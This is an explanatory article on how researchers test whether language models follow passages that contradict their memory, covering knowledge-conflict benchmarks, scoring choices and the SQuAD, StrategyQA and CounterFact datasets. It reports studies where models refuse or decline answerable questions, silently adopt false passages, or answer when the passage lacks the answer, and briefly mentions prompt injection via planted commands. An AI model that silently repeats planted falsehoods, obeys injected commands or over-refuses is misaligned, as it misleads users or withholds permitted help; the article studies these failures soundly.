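# Testing whether language models follow conflicting or unfamiliar context: SQuAD, StrategyQA and CounterFact

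## What it means for a model to follow its context

Context-faithfulness means that a language model answers a question according to the passage in its prompt, whether or not the passage is true. The model could instead answer from what it learned in training. Usually both sources give the same answer, so nobody can tell which one the model used. To find out, researchers test models on questions from standard datasets. Some datasets are ordinary, such as SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia paragraphs) and StrategyQA (true-or-false questions that take several facts to answer). Others, such as CounterFact, contain false facts on purpose.

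Parametric knowledge is the usual name for what a model learned in training and can state without a passage. The name comes from the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) contrasts parametric knowledge with information the model receives when it is used. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, call this information contextual knowledge. In both terms, "knowledge" means only that the model can output the fact.

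One reason to want a model to follow a passage in its prompt over its own memory is that facts change. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives the example of the men's football world champions. Argentina held the title from 2022 until Spain won the 2026 final, and a model whose training ended before that match will keep naming Argentina unless the prompt includes the result. Other facts, such as the terms of somebody's tenancy agreement, never reach the training data. A model's memory also has gaps and errors even where the facts are old and public. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives these weaknesses as the reason for web search and for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search component finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. The search is wasted if the model then answers from memory. It can also mislead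 readers, who see a source next to the answer and assume the answer came from it.

Passages can also be wrong. *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models* (Wang, Feng et al., 2023) lists misinformation as a cause of conflict, along with updates and time-sensitive facts. Whether a model should follow a false passage depends on its task, but context-faithfulness measures only whether it does.

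### Germany and Taiwan

The standard illustration comes from Longpre and colleagues. They ask a model whom the US fought in the First World War and give it a passage reporting that the United States declared war on Germany on April 6, 1917. The model correctly answers "Germany", but it could have taken that answer from either the passage or its parameters. The researchers then replace "Germany" with "Taiwan" in the passage and change nothing else. The passage answer, which is the answer that the passage supports, is now "Taiwan". The model still answers "Germany". Since that word no longer appears in the passage, the model must have drawn on its parameters.

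The false passage about a war on Taiwan helps show whether a model's answer comes from the passage or from what the model learned in training, since the two normally give the same word. Using it as a test doesn't imply that models should report false claims.

The example was one of many. Longpre and colleagues trained T5, a text-generating model from Google, on Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries with Wikipedia passages. They kept only the questions the model answered correctly from the original passage, and edited those passages to give a new answer. The model rarely gave the new answer more than half the time. It gave the original answer in up to 20% of cases, and a version they had trained on questions about news articles did so in up to 75%.

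Some later models behave very differently from T5. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put one contradicting sentence before each of 450 factual questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. But the same experiments suggest that the problem remains. When the model had answered the question in an earlier turn, before seeing the contradicting sentence, Claude's rate fell to 85.1% and GPT-5.5's to 84.0%. Even without answering first, Llama 4 Maverick followed the sentence only 72.0% of the time on the one-third of questions with the best-known subjects.

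Smaller models score much lower on edited passages than on the originals. Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *Two Views, Two Strengths*, ran six open models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on Natural Questions passages with a swapped answer. They scored each output from 0 to 100 by its word overlap with the answer in the passage. The average was 56.9 on the swapped passages and 76.0 on the original passages for the same questions. The passages may explain part of the difference between these models and the commercial ones. A paragraph with one name swapped still contains details that fit the old name, while a single sentence has no surrounding text to contradict it. Jeripity Venkata proposes this as the reason earlier studies disagreed, but did not test it directly.

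### Conflicting, unknown and agreeing items

What a test question measures depends on the model's memory answer, the answer it would have given without the passage. On a conflicting item, the memory answer differs from the passage answer, as with Germany and Taiwan. On an agreeing item, the two are the same. On an unknown item, the model has no settled memory answer, so the passage is new information.

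These labels describe a question together with a particular model, so one edited passage can be a conflicting item for a large model and an unknown item for a small one. Confusing the two can make a model seem better at following context over memory than it is. Fouilhé and colleagues gave 31 models a false statement followed by a question about the same fact. Small models hardly ever answered with a book's true author, which looks like excellent context-faithfulness. But when Fouilhé and colleagues removed the false statement and tested recall alone, the GPT-2 models and the Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters recalled none of the authors, so they had no memorized answer for the passage to override. By contrast, models with at least 1.4 billion parameters recalled 85% or more of world capitals and official languages, so a false statement that prevailed there had overridden a memorized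 answer.

The same doubt applies to the high rates for commercial models, though only weakly to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude answered only 52.0% of Jeripity Venkata's questions correctly without a document, so it may not have known many of the items, but it still followed the contradicting sentence 98.7% of the time on the best-known third of the subjects.

Papers differ in what they count as a conflict, which matters when comparing their numbers. *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) counts a question as conflicting whenever the model fails to answer it correctly without the passage, so it includes questions whose answers the model doesn't know. Under this rule, 99.34% of the Natural Questions items are conflicting for OPT-6.7B, a model with very little factual recall.

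Jiang and colleagues ask the model each question in three phrasings without a passage. They treat the fact as known if the model gets all three right, treat the model's memory as wrong if it misses all three, and discard the rest as uncertain. They then sort the cases by whether the model's memory and the passage are correct. In "correction" the memory is wrong and the passage is right, in "resistance" the memory is right and the passage is wrong, and in "agreement" both are right. They reward the memory answer in resistance cases, so a model that scores high there scores low on context-faithfulness.

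Inventing facts is a cleaner way to get items that models don't know. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026) has models write text from factual, counterfactual and fictional data. Conflict between the data and what the models knew had a mild effect. The main judge, a language model, rated the counterfactual items 0.05 points below the factual ones on a five-point scale, though with another judge model, the difference was three to four times higher.

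Agreeing items, where the passage and the model's memory give the same answer, serve as a control. A right answer on them does not show whether the model used the passage. But a method that pushes a model away from its memory can spoil answers that were already right, and only agreeing items will reveal this.

The three relations do not cover cases where the passage lacks the answer, such as when a search returns the wrong page. The faithful response is then to report that the passage does not contain the answer. Lee and colleagues gave their six models such passages and told them to reply "unknown" if the answer was missing. The models did so only 44.1% of the time on average, and the best model 47.5%.

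### What can come out

A model given the Taiwan passage can return the passage answer (Taiwan), the memory answer (Germany), or another answer (such as France), or it can refuse to answer.

Longpre and colleagues read 40 outputs in the "something else" category, which matched neither the original answer nor the substitute of the same type that they had put in the passage. Of these, 47.5% were invented answers that did not appear in the passage. For example, when the meaning of "El Pollo Loco" was changed from "The Crazy Chicken" to "Chile", the model answered "the oiled bird". Another 17.5% were stray pieces of the passage, and 12.5% were different answers that happened to be correct. A further 20% were the original or substitute answer in other words, such as "Amsterdam" for "New Amsterdam", which strict string matching had rejected. The sample is small, but the model had answered every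 one of these questions correctly before the edit, so a conflict can evidently lead a model to give neither answer.

Researchers must decide how to count refusals. Jeripity Venkata puts them in a "neither" category with hedged replies. After the model had committed to an answer of its own, 25.5% of DeepSeek V3's replies fell into this category, compared with 0.7 to 5.9% for the other four models. Dropping those replies would therefore give a different rate for DeepSeek than counting them as failures. A developer might also want more refusals. Longpre and colleagues found their model less confident on the edited passage than on the original in about 74% of cases close to its training data, so a system could decline to answer below some level of confidence. They note that this would replace wrong answers with no answers, and the model would still ignore the passage.

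Wang and colleagues would prefer that the model give both answers and let the user decide. That output doesn't fit neatly into any of the four categories.

### How a model picks its next word

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Given "The capital of Hungary is", an example from Fouilhé and colleagues, a model will probably continue with "Budapest". Under greedy decoding, the software always picks the most probable token. Under sampling, it draws at random according to the probabilities, so it sometimes picks a less probable token. In either case, regular decoding means generating from the passage and the question without correcting these probabilities.

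The passage acts on the answer by changing the probabilities. Write *x* for the question, *c* for the passage and *y*<sub><*t*</sub> for the tokens that the model has already produced. The same model then yields two distributions for the next token *y*<sub>*t*</sub>:

- without the passage, *p*(*y*<sub>*t*</sub> | *x*, *y*<sub><*t*</sub>)
- with the passage, *p*(*y*<sub>*t*</sub> | *x*, *c*, *y*<sub><*t*</sub>)

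Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives "Germany" a probability of 0.90 and "Taiwan" 0.0001 without the passage. With the edited passage, the probabilities are 0.50 and 0.40. The passage has made "Taiwan" four thousand times more probable, but greedy decoding still outputs "Germany". Sampling would output "Taiwan" 40% of the time.

Real shifts can be larger still. On 200 Natural Questions items with swapped answers, Lee and colleagues measured the ratio of the passage answer's probability to the memory answer's, then replaced the relevant passage with an unrelated one. For Llama-3.1-8B, which showed the smallest shift of the models tested, the typical ratio fell by a factor of about fifteen million. A model that gives the memory answer may therefore still have been affected by the passage, but not enough to overcome the memory answer's higher initial probability. Several of the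 methods for raising context-faithfulness work by amplifying the shift.

### The order of an evaluation

Testing whether a model follows its context takes several steps, each of which depends on the one before. The researcher first decides which answer counts as correct. If a passage has been edited to replace "Germany" with "Taiwan", for example, the target could be either name. The researcher then chooses the items and checks the passages. If the target is "Taiwan", the passage has to support that answer and not still name Germany elsewhere. Next, a closed-book probe presents each question without its passage to sort the items into conflicting, unknown and agreeing ones for that model. The researcher then sets a scoring rule that covers outputs such as "the Taiwanese" or "Taiwan, according to the text". After that, the researcher can compare regular decoding with methods meant to improve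 on it, using the same items for each. The last step is to repeat the comparison on other datasets and model families, since a method that helps one model with swapped names may do nothing for another model on SQuAD.

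## Choosing which answer counts as right

A model reads the edited passage about the First World War and answers "Taiwan". This is correct on NQ-Swap, a set of Natural Questions items with swapped answers in their passages. It is wrong if the target is the true answer. It is also wrong if the model is supposed to disclose the conflict, because a one-word answer doesn't tell the reader that the model had learned something else.

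Jin, Yang and Chen (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, measured how much a model's score depends on which answer counts as right. They gave five open models the same questions and passages under two instructions. The first was to answer strictly according to the passage, and the passage's answer counted as right. The second was to treat the passage as possibly misleading and prioritize the facts, and only the true answer counted. On false facts from CounterFact, Qwen2.5-14B scored 100.0% under the first instruction and 36.0% under the second. It answered 92.8% of the questions correctly without a passage, so ignorance doesn't explain the low score. The other four models scored 96.0% to 99.8% for following the passage and 10.0% to 46.2% for giving the true answer.

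A model that always copied the passage would score 100% when the passage's answer counts as right and 0% when the true answer does. The truth-seeking instruction therefore had some effect, but every model gave the true answer less than half the time.

### Following a false passage or resisting it

NQ-Swap, ConFiQA and the counterfactual part of FaithEval test context-faithfulness, which people need when they ask what a contract or company policy states. ConFiQA pairs each question with both an original and a counterfactual passage, so the effect of a conflict is easy to see. In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested 39 open models on 791 of these questions, instructing them to answer only from the passage. Llama-3.3-70B gave the right answer for 86.35% of the original passages and 34.51% of the counterfactual ones. The best score on the counterfactual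 passages was 54.24%, from Qwen3.6-27B in its reasoning mode.

Wu, Wu and Zou, in *ClashEval* (2024), set the opposite target for false passages. They count the true answer as right, whether it comes from the passage or from the model's memory. They had GPT-4o generate 1,294 questions on six subjects, including drug dosages, news and Olympic records, from pages that contain the answers. They then altered the answers in the pages by varying amounts, multiplying numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10 and changing a name like Bob Green slightly (Rob Greene) or absurdly (Blob Lawnface).

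GPT-4o and Claude Opus rank in opposite orders depending on which answer counts as right. When the model's own answer was right and the page was wrong, GPT-4o gave the page's answer in 60.8% of cases and Claude Opus in 31.3%, so a measure of context-faithfulness would put GPT-4o far ahead. ClashEval measures accuracy instead, and Claude Opus came first of six models with 74.3%, against 61.5% for GPT-4o. Both models used the page's answer about 90% of the time when only the page was right, so Claude Opus did not get its score by distrusting every page. ClashEval deliberately includes such cases because a model could otherwise get a perfect score by ignoring all pages.

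Jiang and colleagues' TriState-Bench also counts the true answer as right, but it reports correction, resistance and agreement separately. With regular decoding, four models of 7 to 13 billion parameters gave exactly the reference answer in 59.50% to 91.25% of correction cases, where the passage is right and the model's memory is wrong, and in 64.75% to 93.75% of agreement cases. They did so in only 1.00% to 5.25% of resistance cases, where the memory is right and the passage is wrong. For example, all four models named Paris as the capital of France without a passage but switched to Lyon after reading one that named Lyon, an answer that NQ-Swap would count as correct.

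A method can likewise count as an improvement on one benchmark and a setback on another. Jiang and colleagues' own decoding method raised the resistance scores to between 15.75% and 33.25%, but each of those gains would be a loss by NQ-Swap's standard.

Correction and resistance are hard to combine because prompts that call for one can look the same as prompts that call for the other. To do well on both, a model needs some other sign of which source to trust, which could be its confidence in its own answer. Wu and colleagues found that models took the page's answer less often when they had given their own answer a higher probability. When that probability was 10 percentage points higher, models took the page's answer roughly 1 to 4.5 points less often, depending on the subject. Models also adopted an altered answer less often the further it was from their own. Both tendencies help on ClashEval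 and hurt on NQ-Swap.

### Disclosing the conflict

A reply that gives only one source's answer, even the right one, hides the disagreement from the user. Wang and colleagues want the user to decide, so they count a reply as fully right only if it contains both the context's answer and the model's answer from memory. They take the memory answer to be whatever the model gave when they asked the question without the context. A reply can therefore be right even if neither answer is true, because it is scored on whether it accurately reports what each source contains.

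When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to give one answer from the passage and another from its own knowledge, it got both right in 3.1% of cases and mostly returned a single answer. They raised the figure to 56.9% with a prompt that separated the two sources using words such as "solely" and "disregard" and repeated the question between the answers. Much of the initial failure therefore came from how they had written the first prompt.

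A stricter test is whether models disclose a conflict without being asked for both answers. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* tested this on five recent models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The researchers kept only questions that all five answered reliably without a passage, then supplied a text that argued for a wrong option. The models had to write a short justification and pick an option. Every prompt contained a conflict, but only about a third of the responses flagged it.

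The study distinguishes silent adoption, in which the model takes the wrong answer without comment, from flagged adoption, in which it mentions the conflict but still takes the wrong answer. Both replies match NQ-Swap's target because both contain the passage answer, but only the flagged one gives a reader a reason to check. Gemini and the two open models, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro, noted the conflict more often in their reasoning than in the justification that a user would see, while Claude noted it more often in the justification.

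The researchers also placed the false documents inside realistic requests, such as updating a personal blog or drafting an official leaflet. They scored, among other things, whether the model did the task, flagged the false claim, corrected it and made clear which statements came from the document. GPT-5.4 tended to do the task and correct the claim. Claude Sonnet 5 refused more often, but was less likely to flag the conflict when it did comply. The researchers expected a well-calibrated model to comply less and flag more as the risks rose, but none of the five models did so consistently. Flagging also depended heavily on how believable the document was, falling from nearly all cases for the least plausible documents to about a quarter for the most plausible, which users are least likely to recognise as false.

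### The same facts under different tasks

These benchmarks differ in their questions and passages as well as their targets, so comparing their scores doesn't isolate the effect of the target. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2026) kept the facts constant and changed what the model had to do with them. They asked each model about candidate answers to find out which one it believed, then supplied passages that agreed with the belief, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it implausibly. For example, if a model believed that boulders had caused the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a plausible contradiction would give the planet's gravity as the cause, and an implausible one would give an alien dance party.

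One of their questions concerns the most common occupation in Kodimunai, a village whose residents the model believes to be mostly fishers. The passage reports that many residents work in IT, medicine, engineering and trading. The right answer then depends on the instruction:

- If the model must use only the passage, the right choice is IT, medicine, engineering and trading.
- If it must ignore the passage and use its own beliefs, the right choice is fishing.
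- If it must combine the passage with its own knowledge, it has to select both.

Sun and colleagues added two tasks. In the first, the model copies the sentence that answers the question. In the second, it reads two contradictory passages and should report both answers. They tested GPT-5.2 and five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

Models were less accurate when the passage contradicted them, whether they were told to ignore the passage or to use only the passage. When told to ignore it, GPT-5.2 was right 89.2% of the time if the passage agreed with it, 71.8% if the passage contradicted it implausibly, and only 33.7% if the contradiction was plausible. When it was told to use only the passage, its accuracy was about 31 points lower for implausible contradictions than for passages that agreed with it. Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy fell from 87.4% to 41.6% in the same comparison. Contradictions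 made little difference when the task was to copy a sentence, and some models did slightly better on the implausible passages.

The models' scores are not strictly comparable, because Sun and colleagues built a separate set of questions from each model's beliefs. GPT-5.2 had 7,250 questions and OLMo2-7B only 177. Comparing one model's scores across tasks is sounder, and it shows that whether a change is an improvement depends on which answer counts as right. Adding an explanation to the plausible contradictions raised Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy from 70.2% to 85.5% when the model had to use the passage, but lowered it from 25.7% to 4.1% when the model had to ignore the passage.

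The grader also has to use the answer that was chosen as right. Sun and colleagues used GPT-4o to grade 50 free-text answers and compared its grades with two people's. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.90 between the two people and averaged 0.79 between GPT-4o and each person. In one case, the passage claimed that motor oil and sandpaper would cure a toothache at home. The question was whether home treatment is possible, and the reference answer was yes. The tested model gave that answer and repeated the passage's advice, but GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous. A grader that relies on its own knowledge instead of the reference answer will understate context-faithfulness, especially on the counterfactual passages meant to measure it. Zhang and colleagues also used a language model as grader, so this could explain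 part of the gap they found on ConFiQA.

### False and planted text

One objection to rewarding models for following passages is that many come from unchecked sources. Wu and colleagues cite Google's AI summaries, which told people to eat rocks and put glue on pizza, presumably because the search had returned mistaken or satirical pages. Their own questions include some about maximum drug doses, where a copied error could injure someone. Attackers can also plant text. Sun and colleagues warn that blindly following the context could increase the risk of prompt injection, in which a document contains commands meant for the model.

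The reply is that the instruction determines which answer counts as right. Jin and colleagues argue that a user who asks about a document wants the document's answer, while a user who asks for the truth wants a model that can doubt the document. A grader can therefore mark "Taiwan" right for the first user and wrong for the second without contradiction. The reply also helps with commands planted in a text, since a model can answer questions about the text without obeying it. For example, it can report that a web page contains an order to reveal a password without revealing the password.

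This seems correct as an account of scoring, but it offers less reassurance about safety. Many prompts contain no rule for conflicts, so somebody has to choose a default. Wu and colleagues, for instance, based their main prompt on common templates for search-and-answer systems and counted the true answer as right. Even clear instructions don't always produce the requested answer, as the results for GPT-5.2 and Qwen2.5-14B show. Jin and colleagues found that, on the three datasets with false passages, 57.9% of replies under the truth-seeking instruction still gave the false answer and 25.8% gave the true one.

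The wording of the instruction has some influence. When Wu and colleagues told GPT-4 to use reasonable judgment, it took the page's answer less often than when they demanded literal adherence. But Sun and colleagues found that stronger wording can lower scores. OLMo2-7B's average across their tasks fell from 45.21 with a mild instruction to 30.83 with a forceful one, while Mistral-7B's rose slightly.

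A high score for context-faithfulness is therefore no evidence that a model will answer correctly despite a false passage when a user wants the truth. That requires a separate test, preferably on the same questions. Jin and colleagues report one score for each instruction, averaged over ordinary and false passages, so a model that always answers from the passage scores well under one instruction and badly under the other.

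### When the passage lacks the answer

In 2018, Pranav Rajpurkar, Robin Jia and Percy Liang released SQuAD 2.0, which combines the original SQuAD with more than 50,000 questions that the passage doesn't answer. Crowdworkers wrote these questions to resemble answerable ones about the same paragraph, so a model can't identify them by an obvious mismatch of topic. On these questions, a model gets full marks if it declines to answer and zero if it gives any answer.

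Lee and colleagues used a FaithEval subset of the same kind to test for "unknown" replies. Factorized contrastive decoding, which separately amplifies the influence of the passage and of the instruction, raised the share of these replies from 44.1% to 50.0%, with a gain for every model, but half of all replies were still wrong.

A model that never answers anything would score 100% on a count of "unknown" replies. Zhang and colleagues address this with PFaithBench, which pairs two passages for each question. One contains the answer, and the other is nearly identical except that the researchers have removed, replaced or blurred the key information. The questions come from SQuAD, ConFiQA and two datasets that require several facts per answer. Over-answering means answering from the altered passage, and over-abstention means declining to answer from the one that contains the answer. To meet the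 strictest score, a model must answer correctly from the passage that contains the answer and reply "I don't know" to the altered one.

Scoring models on pairs changes their ranking. Olmo-3-7B declined to answer on an average of 87.77% of the insufficient passages, the highest of the 39 models, so it would have ranked first on a test made only of unanswerable questions. But it also declined on 48.38% of the sufficient passages and handled only 32.39% of the pairs correctly. Qwen3.5-9B in reasoning mode did best on pairs, with 64.38%.

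But 34 of the 39 models over-answered more than they over-abstained, on average over the four parts of the benchmark. Reasoning often made this worse. When the passage was insufficient, Qwen3.6-27B still answered 27.85% of the time without its reasoning mode and 56.56% with it. For Qwen3.5-9B, however, reasoning cut the rate from 32.13% to 17.32%. Zhang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that reinforcement learning encourages over-answering because it often rewards correct answers and treats an appropriate "I don't know" as an error.

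Every model sometimes answered from memory when the passage didn't contain the answer, and in most model families the larger models did so more. Some of these unsupported answers were true. If someone deletes the enemy's name from the passage about the First World War, "Germany" is still the true answer, but giving it is a failure of context-faithfulness because the passage no longer supports it.

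Pairing each question with both a sufficient and an insufficient passage also matters in training. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer multi-fact questions and decline single-fact ones, so the question type alone indicated whether to answer. The model then answered 63.40% of multi-fact questions with insufficient passages and declined 61.68% of single-fact questions with sufficient ones. It had apparently learned to recognize the dataset instead of checking the passage. Training on both passages for each question prevented most of this.

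The correct score for a refusal therefore depends on the passage and the task. A refusal is right when the passage lacks the answer, and wrong on NQ-Swap, where the passage always contains one. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* uses realistic tasks in which refusing can be a reasonable response to a false document, and records whether the model also proposes an alternative.

The table shows which answer counts as right under each target when the question is whom the United States fought in the First World War and the model would answer "Germany" from memory. Context-faithfulness is the target in the rows where the model must answer only from the passage.

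| Passage | Instruction | Correct output | Where this target applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names Germany | Answer only from the passage | "Germany" | SQuAD |
| Names Taiwan | Answer only from the passage | "Taiwan" | NQ-Swap, ConFiQA |
| Names Taiwan | Give the true answer, as the passage may mislead | "Germany" | Jin and colleagues, truth-seeking instruction |
| Names Taiwan | General search-and-answer prompt with no rule for conflicts | "Germany" | ClashEval |
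| Names Taiwan | Ignore the passage | "Germany" | Sun and colleagues |
| Names Taiwan | Answer from the passage and from your own knowledge | "Taiwan" and "Germany" | Wang and colleagues |
| Names Taiwan | Write a leaflet based on the passage | A leaflet that flags and corrects the claim, or a refusal with an alternative | *Choosing a Side is not Enough* |
| Names no enemy | Answer only from the passage, or reply "unknown" | "unknown" | SQuAD 2.0, FaithEval's unanswerable subset, PFaithBench |

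## What SQuAD, StrategyQA and CounterFact contain

Researchers usually take the questions and passages for these tests from datasets built for other purposes. SQuAD was built to test reading comprehension. Natural Questions came out of work on answering search queries, StrategyQA out of work on reasoning, and CounterFact out of an attempt to change single facts inside a model. A score on any of them therefore also depends on abilities other than context-faithfulness. A model can fail on StrategyQA because it reasons badly, and it can do well on SQuAD without having to choose between the passage and its memory.

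### SQuAD

Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, from 536 articles chosen at random from the 10,000 most prominent on English Wikipedia. They split the articles into paragraphs, then paid crowdworkers to write up to five questions about each paragraph and highlight the answers in the text. This produced 107,785 questions. Every answer is a span, meaning an unbroken stretch of words from the paragraph.

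In one SQuAD paragraph, precipitation "falls under gravity". The question is "What causes precipitation to fall?" and the answer is "gravity". The model receives both the paragraph and the question, so it can get full marks by copying one word.

The researchers told SQuAD's crowdworkers to write questions in their own words and disabled copying and pasting. All 192 questions they examined differed in vocabulary or grammar from the sentence that held the answer, but only 13.6% required the reader to combine several sentences. A simple statistical system they built found the right sentence 79.3% of the time, yet its answer exactly matched a reference answer only about 40% of the time, so much of the difficulty lay in deciding where the answer began and ended.

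When Rajpurkar and colleagues compared one crowdworker's answers to SQuAD questions with those of other crowdworkers, 77.0% matched exactly. Most mismatches came from optional words, as when one answer was "monsoon trough" and another was "movement of the monsoon trough". So a model can lose points on SQuAD even when it answers correctly from the passage.

A high score on SQuAD shows that a model can find and copy an answer, but not that it would follow a passage that contradicts its memory, because the passages are ordinary Wikipedia text and their answers are normally true. Memory helps less than one might expect, though. Without the passage, LLaMA2-13B, an open model from Meta, could answer only about 18% of the SQuAD questions that Yuan and colleagues gave it.

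Some SQuAD questions have no definite answer without the passage. For example, "What Shakespeare scholar is currently on the faculty?" doesn't name a university. The passage lists David Bevington, but no model could know that answer from the question alone, however much it has learned. SQuAD therefore mostly tests whether a model can use information that is new to it, as it must when someone asks about their own tenancy agreement.

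The original SQuAD paper describes version 1.0. Later studies, including the one by Yuan and colleagues, generally use version 1.1. Rajpurkar and colleagues report similar results on the two versions.

### Natural Questions

SQuAD's crowdworkers could see the paragraph while writing their questions, and they often borrowed its words. *Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, 2019) took its questions from people who were looking for information. It collected queries of at least eight words that several people had typed into Google within a short period, and kept those with a Wikipedia page among the top five results. An annotator then searched that page for a long answer, usually a paragraph, that contained everything needed to answer the question. Where possible, the annotator also marked a short answer inside it, typically a name or another entity.

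One query was "what color was john wilkes booth's hair". The long answer is a paragraph describing Booth's appearance, and the short answer is "jet-black". Other queries have no short answer. For "why does queen elizabeth sign her name elizabeth r", the annotator found a paragraph that explains the royal signature but no phrase in it that answers the question. Annotators found a long answer for 49% of the queries and a short or yes/no answer for 36%. The public release has 307,373 training questions and 7,830 development questions that researchers use for evaluation. Google holds back another 7,842 for testing.

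The original Natural Questions task is harder than the version used in most of the experiments described here. Kwiatkowski and colleagues give the system an entire Wikipedia page, and it must find the relevant part or report that there is none. Yuan and colleagues supply only the long answer, a short text known to contain the information the model needs. Both report scores on Natural Questions, but the scores aren't comparable.

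The answer key also has errors. Four experts reviewed a sample and accepted 84% of the short answers as correct. A model that answers correctly from the passage will therefore sometimes be marked wrong.

As with SQuAD, a correct answer on Natural Questions doesn't by itself show whether the model got it from the passage. LLaMA2-13B had already learned roughly 23% of the answers in the sample that Yuan and colleagues used. But many of the short answers are names of people, places or organisations, which a researcher can replace with other names of the same kind. This made the dataset convenient for Longpre and colleagues, who wanted passages that contradict what a model has learned.

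### StrategyQA

StrategyQA contains 2,780 yes/no questions, such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" To answer this one, a reader has to work out when Aristotle lived and when the laptop was invented, then compare the dates, but the question doesn't mention these steps. *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (Geva, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021) contrasts it with "Was Aristotle alive when the laptop was invented?", which requires the same facts but makes the comparison explicit.

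The questions take about three steps on average. "Can a microwave melt a Toyota Prius battery?" takes four:

1. What kind of battery does a Prius use?
2. What material is that battery made of?
3. At what temperature does the material melt?
4. Can a microwave reach that temperature?

To collect StrategyQA's questions, Geva and colleagues gave each crowdworker a term from Wikipedia, such as "silk", and the answer the question should have. The worker wrote a question and listed the facts behind it. Another worker divided the question into steps, and three more searched Wikipedia for paragraphs that answered each step. The researchers also tested every new question on a set of language models and rejected it if too many models answered correctly. They rejected 3,305 questions this way, more than they kept.

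In a context-faithfulness test, the model sees the question and the paragraphs, but it can't copy the answer because the paragraphs don't contain it. For "Would a monocle be appropriate for a cyclop?", the relevant facts in the text are that a cyclops has one eye and that a monocle is for one eye. The model has to combine these facts and answer "yes". A "no" doesn't show whether the model ignored the text or used it and drew the wrong conclusion.

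Results from Geva and colleagues suggest that weak reasoning was a large part of why earlier models did poorly on StrategyQA. They trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on related tasks and then on StrategyQA. It answered 63.6% of the test questions correctly without paragraphs and 70.7% with the paragraphs that the workers had chosen. People with access to Wikipedia answered 87% of a sample correctly, so the paragraphs closed less than a third of the gap between RoBERTa and people. Later models reason better. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, FLAN-T5-11B, a Google model trained to follow instructions, reached 92.84% when given the paragraphs.

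Guessing also raises the scores. About 47% of the training questions have the answer "yes", so a model that always answered "no" would score about 53%. OPT-6.7B, an older open model, scored 47.51% with the paragraphs in its prompt, which is worse than that. Such a score reveals nothing about whether the model paid attention to the text. Higher scores need a correction too. If a model works out the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest, its expected accuracy is

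*k* + (1 − *k*)/2

so an accuracy of 80% would mean that it had worked out only 60% of the answers. Real models don't divide so neatly into knowing and guessing, but the formula gives an idea of how much luck a StrategyQA score can contain.

The paragraphs are also sometimes incomplete. Experts checked the paragraphs that a single worker had found for each of 100 questions, and judged them sufficient for 79. Geva and colleagues estimate that combining the work of three people raises this to 88%. For the remaining questions, a model that relied only on the passage would have to answer "can't tell", but the format allows only "yes" or "no". The model needs some parametric knowledge, or luck, to get these questions right, so a perfect score on StrategyQA doesn't show that it relied only on the context.

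### CounterFact

CounterFact is the only one of these datasets that contains false statements by design, and it has no passages. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced it to test a method for changing a single fact by adjusting a model's parameters. It uses false statements because a model is unlikely to have learned them already, and inserting a statement that already has some probability under the model would be too easy a test.

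CounterFact has 21,919 records, each containing a subject, a relation, a true object and a false object. In one record, the subject is Gazi University and the prompt is the unfinished sentence "The headquarters of Gazi University is in". The true object is Ankara and the false one is Glasgow. Meng and colleagues drew the false objects from those that occur with the same relation in other records, so the false object in this example is also a city.

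The record also contains prompts for checking the effects of the edit:

- Two rephrasings, such as "Gazi University is headquartered in", show whether the change survives a different wording.
- Ten prompts about other subjects, such as the Turkish Historical Society, show whether the edit has spread. The society should still be in Ankara.
- Open-ended prompts, such as "The headquarters of Gazi University is surrounded by restaurants including", show whether the model writes as though the university were in Glasgow.

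In the original test, the model sees only these prompts. Meng and colleagues alter its parameters and then compare the probabilities of the two objects. A record counts as a success if "Glasgow" has become more probable than "Ankara". A high score means that the edit worked, but it doesn't measure whether the model follows a passage.

Two details of the dataset could mislead someone using it to test context-faithfulness. Each record includes reference texts from Wikipedia about other subjects for which the false object is correct. For the Gazi University record, they would be about institutions that really are in Glasgow. Meng and colleagues use these texts to judge whether the edited model's writing has the right vocabulary, and never give them to the model. The paper also reports EM, which means exact match in most work on question answering but here means efficacy magnitude, the average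 amount by which the false object's probability exceeds the true one's.

To test context-faithfulness with CounterFact, a researcher has to supply the passage and usually the question. The shortest passage is the completed sentence, "The headquarters of Gazi University is in Glasgow." A researcher could also ask a language model to write a paragraph about the university's Scottish campus, or change the city in a real article about the university. These would be three different tests of the same fact, since the edited article would probably still contain details that point to Turkey.

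Some other datasets come with passages. *Towards Context-Robust LLMs* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) used ConflictQA, where each question has true evidence and false evidence written by ChatGPT, both in a short and a long version. Studies that use ConflictQA can give models the same text, though they could still differ if they pick the short or long version at random, as Zeng and colleagues did. CounterFact has no common text, so the near-perfect scores that Jin and colleagues reported for following the passage depend on their passages as well as the facts. Another team could write longer or less convincing passages from the same records and get a lower rate from the same models.

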